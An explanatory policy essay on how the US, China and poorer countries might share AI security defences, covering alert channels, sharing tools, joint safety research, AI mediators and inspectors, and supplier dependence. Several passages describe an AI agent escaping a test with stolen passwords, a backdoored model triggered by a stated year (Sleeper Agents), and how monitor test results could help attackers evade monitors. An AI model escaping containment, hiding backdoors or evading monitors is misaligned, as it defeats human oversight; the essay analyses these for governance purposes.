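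These details matter because an alert can be misunderstood. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's network. Even if Washington calls within an hour, Beijing has to decide whether to believe the explanation. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before that happens. Officials who have already discussed smaller incidents will have some idea of what an honest report looks like.

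## Can rivals and unequal countries share defences?

An alert channel lets one government warn another, but joint defence would also mean sharing tools, many of which are as useful for attack as for defence. For example, a government could use an AI model that finds software flaws to fix its own systems or to break into another country's.

Suppose one country lends a rival a model that finds 100 serious flaws in programs both countries use. The rival reports 95 to the programs' makers, who fix them, and keeps five for its spies. Both countries gain from the fixes, but the lender still has five flaws it doesn't know about. If it runs the same model on the same programs, it will probably find most of those five itself.

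The lender also gives up less if the rival would soon have had a similar model anyway. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Lending a model that open ones will match in three months gives away much less than lending one they will match in a year.

### What each kind of sharing reveals

Countries can share much less than a whole model.

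| What a country shares | What the recipient learns | Can the sender take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What went wrong, and perhaps where the sender is weak | No, but the details go out of date |
| Test methods | How to measure an ability, including a dangerous one | No |
| Fixes | Where the flaw was | No |
| Access to a model over the internet | Whatever the model will answer | Yes, except for answers already given |
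| The model itself | Everything it can do, once someone removes the safeguards | No |

The risk mostly rises down the table, but the details can change the order. A report that names an unrepaired flaw in a power station is more dangerous than access to a model with good safeguards. Governments can usually leave such details out. For example, other laboratories can learn that an agent escaped from a test by using stolen passwords without learning whose they were.

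Fixes for open-source programs reach rivals automatically, because anyone can download them. The harder decision is whom to tell before a fix comes out. Early notice helps countries that install patches slowly, but every extra government told could leak the information. If each government independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five governments and about 33 percent with 20.

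Access over the internet can expose the recipient too. A foreign ministry that uses an American company's model to check its code may reveal its weaknesses to that company. Hugging Face avoided this problem in July by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Recipients may therefore want the model itself because the sender would no longer control its use, and senders hesitate to give it for the same reason.

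### Which research rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of joint safety research against four risks. The research could make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a *backdoor* (a hidden way round a system's protections).

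Bucknall and colleagues judged *verification* to be one of the two easier areas. A method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model is unlikely to make models more capable. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also notice how its owners protect it, and a rival could build a backdoor into the method and use it to cheat. They suggest developing these methods in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory, limits what they can see by allowing only certified sensors with a resolution set in advance.

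The other easier area is *protocols*, meaning written procedures and standards. The risk is low because the parties mostly write down what they already know, though governments may try to shape a standard to favour their own companies. One suggested project is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what to report and to whom. The United States and China have published neither a definition nor reporting rules for their new alert channel.

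*Infrastructure*, such as software or computers for safety research, is harder to share. The chips that run a safety experiment can also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the system. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage on a shared system without anyone noticing, but a rival with a secret project would presumably run it elsewhere.

*Evaluations*, or tests of what models can do, are also harder to share. Countries can safely compare how often models give false answers in different languages. But to test a dangerous ability properly, researchers have to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques for doing this can also make the model more useful. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some models. A test of cyberattacks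 may also reveal what the defenders are worried about.

Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for testing the systems that monitor and control AI, which they think carries less risk than testing the models directly. Rivals could therefore compare how well their AI monitors work. They would still have to be careful with the results, because a list of attacks a monitor misses would help anyone trying to get past it.

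The analysis compares the risks of cooperating in different areas but does not measure the benefits, so an area where cooperation carries little risk may not be one where it achieves much. It also predates models that can find software flaws in bulk, and it does not assess joint work on tools for finding them. It supports shared rules and checks better than shared defensive AI tools.

Bucknall and colleagues cite one case of a country sharing a safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. It is much harder to share a model that finds software flaws without also sharing a means of attack, because finding a flaw is most of the work of exploiting it.

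The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, is more optimistic. It calls much safety research an "area of mutual interest" and compares it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information. It includes certain risk evaluations among the areas where rivals could cooperate, though Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to cooperate on. The two positions are compatible if rivals choose tests that reveal little sensitive information. Contributors to the Consensus came from Huawei, Alibaba and Tsinghua University as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But agreement among experts who came to a safety conference doesn't commit their governments.

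### A common enemy

The American and Chinese governments both want to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security, and four participants have written essays on this shared interest.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safeguards for their models, share information about people who have tried to misuse those models, and set up emergency channels. These channels would be particularly useful if a terrorist group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

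Common safeguards would reduce "safety arbitrage", in which attackers choose whichever country's models refuse the least. In the test that Anthropic cited in May, a DeepSeek model complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did. An attacker who can use either will choose the DeepSeek model, so making the American models stricter would not help much. Even a common standard would do little about downloaded models, because users can remove their safeguards.

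Exchanging information about attackers is hard. A prompt that got past one company's safeguards may work on another's, so any report containing it needs protection. The American and Chinese governments also disagree about who counts as malicious, and Beijing might ask for information about a dissident whom Washington would want to protect. They could avoid much of this disagreement by limiting the exchange to a few crimes, such as attacks on hospitals or attempts to make a pathogen.

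Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, recommends something similar in the same collection. Qi wants cooperation to deal with specific problems, proceed in small steps and leave room for economic development. The two countries could begin by separately adopting the same basic safeguards, which would require almost no trust.

The American scholar Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. Laboratories and computers are much harder to spot than missile sites, and O'Hanlon expects cooperation to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant, points out that attackers could move to poorly regulated systems in other countries. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to lead to a wider one.

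### The official talks

Officials from the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Zheng, the talks produced no substantive results because the two countries viewed the threat differently and the US government changed. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails again in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

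Teams from the two countries discussed AI again in September, around the time of their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The agreement on regular talks and an alert channel followed within days. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Trump's public rejection of guardrails in the same week.

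According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. The official agenda is therefore mainly incident reports and test methods, the first two rows of the table. Neither government has offered the other access to its best models.

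Competition continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how that agreement would work.

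Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Publishing a definition of an incident would be a modest result, but it would let officials start using the channel for more than a general promise to talk.

### An AI that both sides can examine

*Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, by Brundage, suggests that AI could help rivals reach such agreements. Both sides would give confidential information to a "mediator AI", which would propose the best compromise by criteria they had agreed on. Each side would first use its own AI to examine the mediator thoroughly.

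Suppose two countries are negotiating over inspections of their data centres. One would accept up to 12 a year, and the other would settle for as few as 8. Neither reveals its limit, so the first offers 4, the second demands 20, and the talks fail. A mediator that knew both limits could propose 10.

However, the proposal can reveal a country's secret limit. If the first country knows that the mediator always picks the midpoint, it can work out from its own limit of 12 and the proposal of 10 that the other's limit was 8. Each country also has a reason to lie. If the first claims a limit of 10, the mediator will propose 9 instead of 10. If the first claims 7 and the second claims 11, the mediator will find no deal, although one exists.

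A cleverer AI would not completely solve this. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can find every worthwhile deal when both sides have private information and may walk away, unless an outsider adds money. An AI mediator could still do better than suspicious diplomats, especially when it can check a country's claims instead of trusting them.

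Checking claims would be the job of an AI inspector. It could read the records in a data centre and report only whether the owner had kept to an agreed limit, so that no foreign official saw the records. Both countries would need to know that:

- the inspector has no backdoor
- the version in the data centre is the one they examined
- it can send out only the agreed answer
- the owner has not given it false records.

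Two countries can already check that they have examined the same model by comparing *cryptographic hashes*, short fingerprints computed from a file. It is harder to prove which model a chip in another country is running, and Bucknall and colleagues say the hardware for verifying how people use computing power is still at an early stage.

Even if the inspector is restricted to yes-or-no answers, a country that could choose its questions freely might learn a great deal, because twenty such answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities. The treaty would have to fix the questions beforehand, much as Open Skies fixes the resolution of the cameras.

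Backdoors are the hardest problem. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Someone who didn't know about the trigger could have tested the model for a long time without seeing anything wrong. The country with weaker AI would have more reason to worry, because its own tools might miss a backdoor that its rival had hidden.

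Brundage calls these uses of AI speculative, and nobody has yet built a mediator or inspector that meets all these conditions. Countries could start with a small conventional program that counts chips or compares two sets of records. It would do much less than an AI inspector, but engineers on both sides could read every line of its code.

### Six response teams

Rich and poor countries usually have less reason to fear each other than rivals do, but poor countries may be unable to use what they receive. According to Global Issues, the UN envoy's figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. That is roughly one team for every 3 million people in rich countries and one for more than 100 million in the poorest. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most must have no team.

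AI could help a small team sort alerts and study an attack, as it helped Hugging Face. But it can't give a team the authority to disconnect a government ministry, or restore files that nobody backed up. A country with no team would first need staff whom banks and hospitals know to call.

Donors also need to know which kind of help would do the most good. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how exposed a country is to AI risks, how well it could cope with a shock, and what it is doing to prepare for later ones. Its suggested measures for cyberattacks include the number of security professionals and how quickly people install patches. A country that is slow to install patches would gain little from another tool for finding flaws. The data may be hard to find, since Gandhi and colleagues had trouble getting up-to-date figures even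 for Australia.

Shared computing pools, which participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed, would reduce what each country spends on chips. A country may need many chips for a few weeks to test a new model or investigate an attack, and very few for the rest of the year. Suppose ten countries each need 500 chips for two weeks a year, at random times. If each bought its own, they would need 5,000 chips in total, which would be idle about 96 percent of the time. A shared pool of 1,000 could serve two countries at once, which would meet demand more than 99 percent of the time.

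The saving depends on the countries having emergencies at different times. If attackers exploit a flaw in a program that all ten countries use, every country will want the chips in the same week, but the pool can serve only two. The members would need a rule for who goes first, and perhaps a contract to rent more chips in an emergency.

They would also have to agree on where to put the chips. The host could cut the others off, and the country that sold the chips might restrict who uses them, as the United States is doing with Chinese customers abroad. Big joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, is nine years behind schedule. Renting existing computers would start a pool sooner than building a new centre, but the members would depend more on the computers' owners.

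### Who gets the restricted models?

In 2026 the most capable models for cybersecurity were American, and their developers restricted who could use them. The clearest example of foreign access is Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on its simulated networks. This access let the institute measure the danger, but it didn't give British hospitals a tool to protect themselves.

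Some foreign defenders received the models' findings instead. Project Glasswing sends reports to open-source maintainers, many of whom live outside the United States. The lead developer of curl, for example, lives in Sweden. Sharing findings lets the AI developer keep control of the model, but the AI developer also decides which programs to examine. It is unlikely to prioritise a tax system that only one small country uses.

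On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

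Foreign defenders who relied on the two Anthropic models went without them for 19 days. A company could probably postpone a routine search for flaws that long, but it could not postpone investigating a break-in. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted only four days and began eight days after the models became available again.

The order also showed foreign governments that Washington could remove a defensive tool at short notice, for reasons they had no say in. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so a foreign hospital or power company can't easily judge how likely another withdrawal is. The United States may have good reasons to restrict a dangerous model, but it could give allied defenders notice or let vetted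 teams keep their access during a review.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Countries that can't get early access to a model could at least use the test results of countries that can. Sharing those results is one purpose of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that better fits its focus on how to test models.

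The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on its accuracy in summarising texts, and in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues report that the members used testing software from Britain and Singapore. Small differences in how they ran the tests affected the results. This matters because a country can't rely on another's safety test if the score depends on who ran it. In 2025 members tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber abilities.

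These exercises help institutes learn to produce results that others can trust. They don't give the network power to make a company hand over a model or delay its release. Access depends on each institute's own arrangements, and the British institute can't necessarily pass on everything a company has shown it. None of the founding members is a low-income country, so the places with the fewest response teams have no direct part in choosing the tests.

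China is not a member either, but Chinese researchers take part in the less formal Singapore meetings, where contributors also included staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Those meetings could be a good place to try a joint test on an open-weight model, because every participant could download the model and nobody would have to reveal a secret one.

### Depending on a few suppliers

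Sharing defences might create a new weakness, because many countries would then depend on a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. A supplier could raise its prices, lose control of its systems or have to obey its government. A mistake would also reach every customer at once. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world.

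However, a poor country that refused shared tools would still depend on foreign software and face foreign attackers, but with fewer defences. If it accepted them, it could reduce the risk of relying on them by installing updates on a few machines first, keeping offline backups, and having a second tool ready. If the main tool is unavailable 5 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, and they fail independently, both will be unavailable at once only 0.5 percent of the time.

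One order from Washington could stop two American AI services at once, so one may not be a reliable backup for the other. A downloaded Chinese model would be a better backup in that respect, since nobody can withdraw it, but it might contain a backdoor. A country could limit this risk by running the model on computers with no internet connection and using it mainly to analyse attacks. The country would need to practise with the model before an emergency, which requires trained staff that many poor countries lack.

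Depending on a foreign supplier matters less for some defences than for others. A repaired program stays repaired after the supplier leaves, and a trained response team keeps most of its skills. But an AI monitor that runs on a foreign company's servers stops working when the company cuts off access. Countries that worry about their suppliers can therefore accept fixes and training fairly freely, and insist on backups and local control only for the services they need every day.
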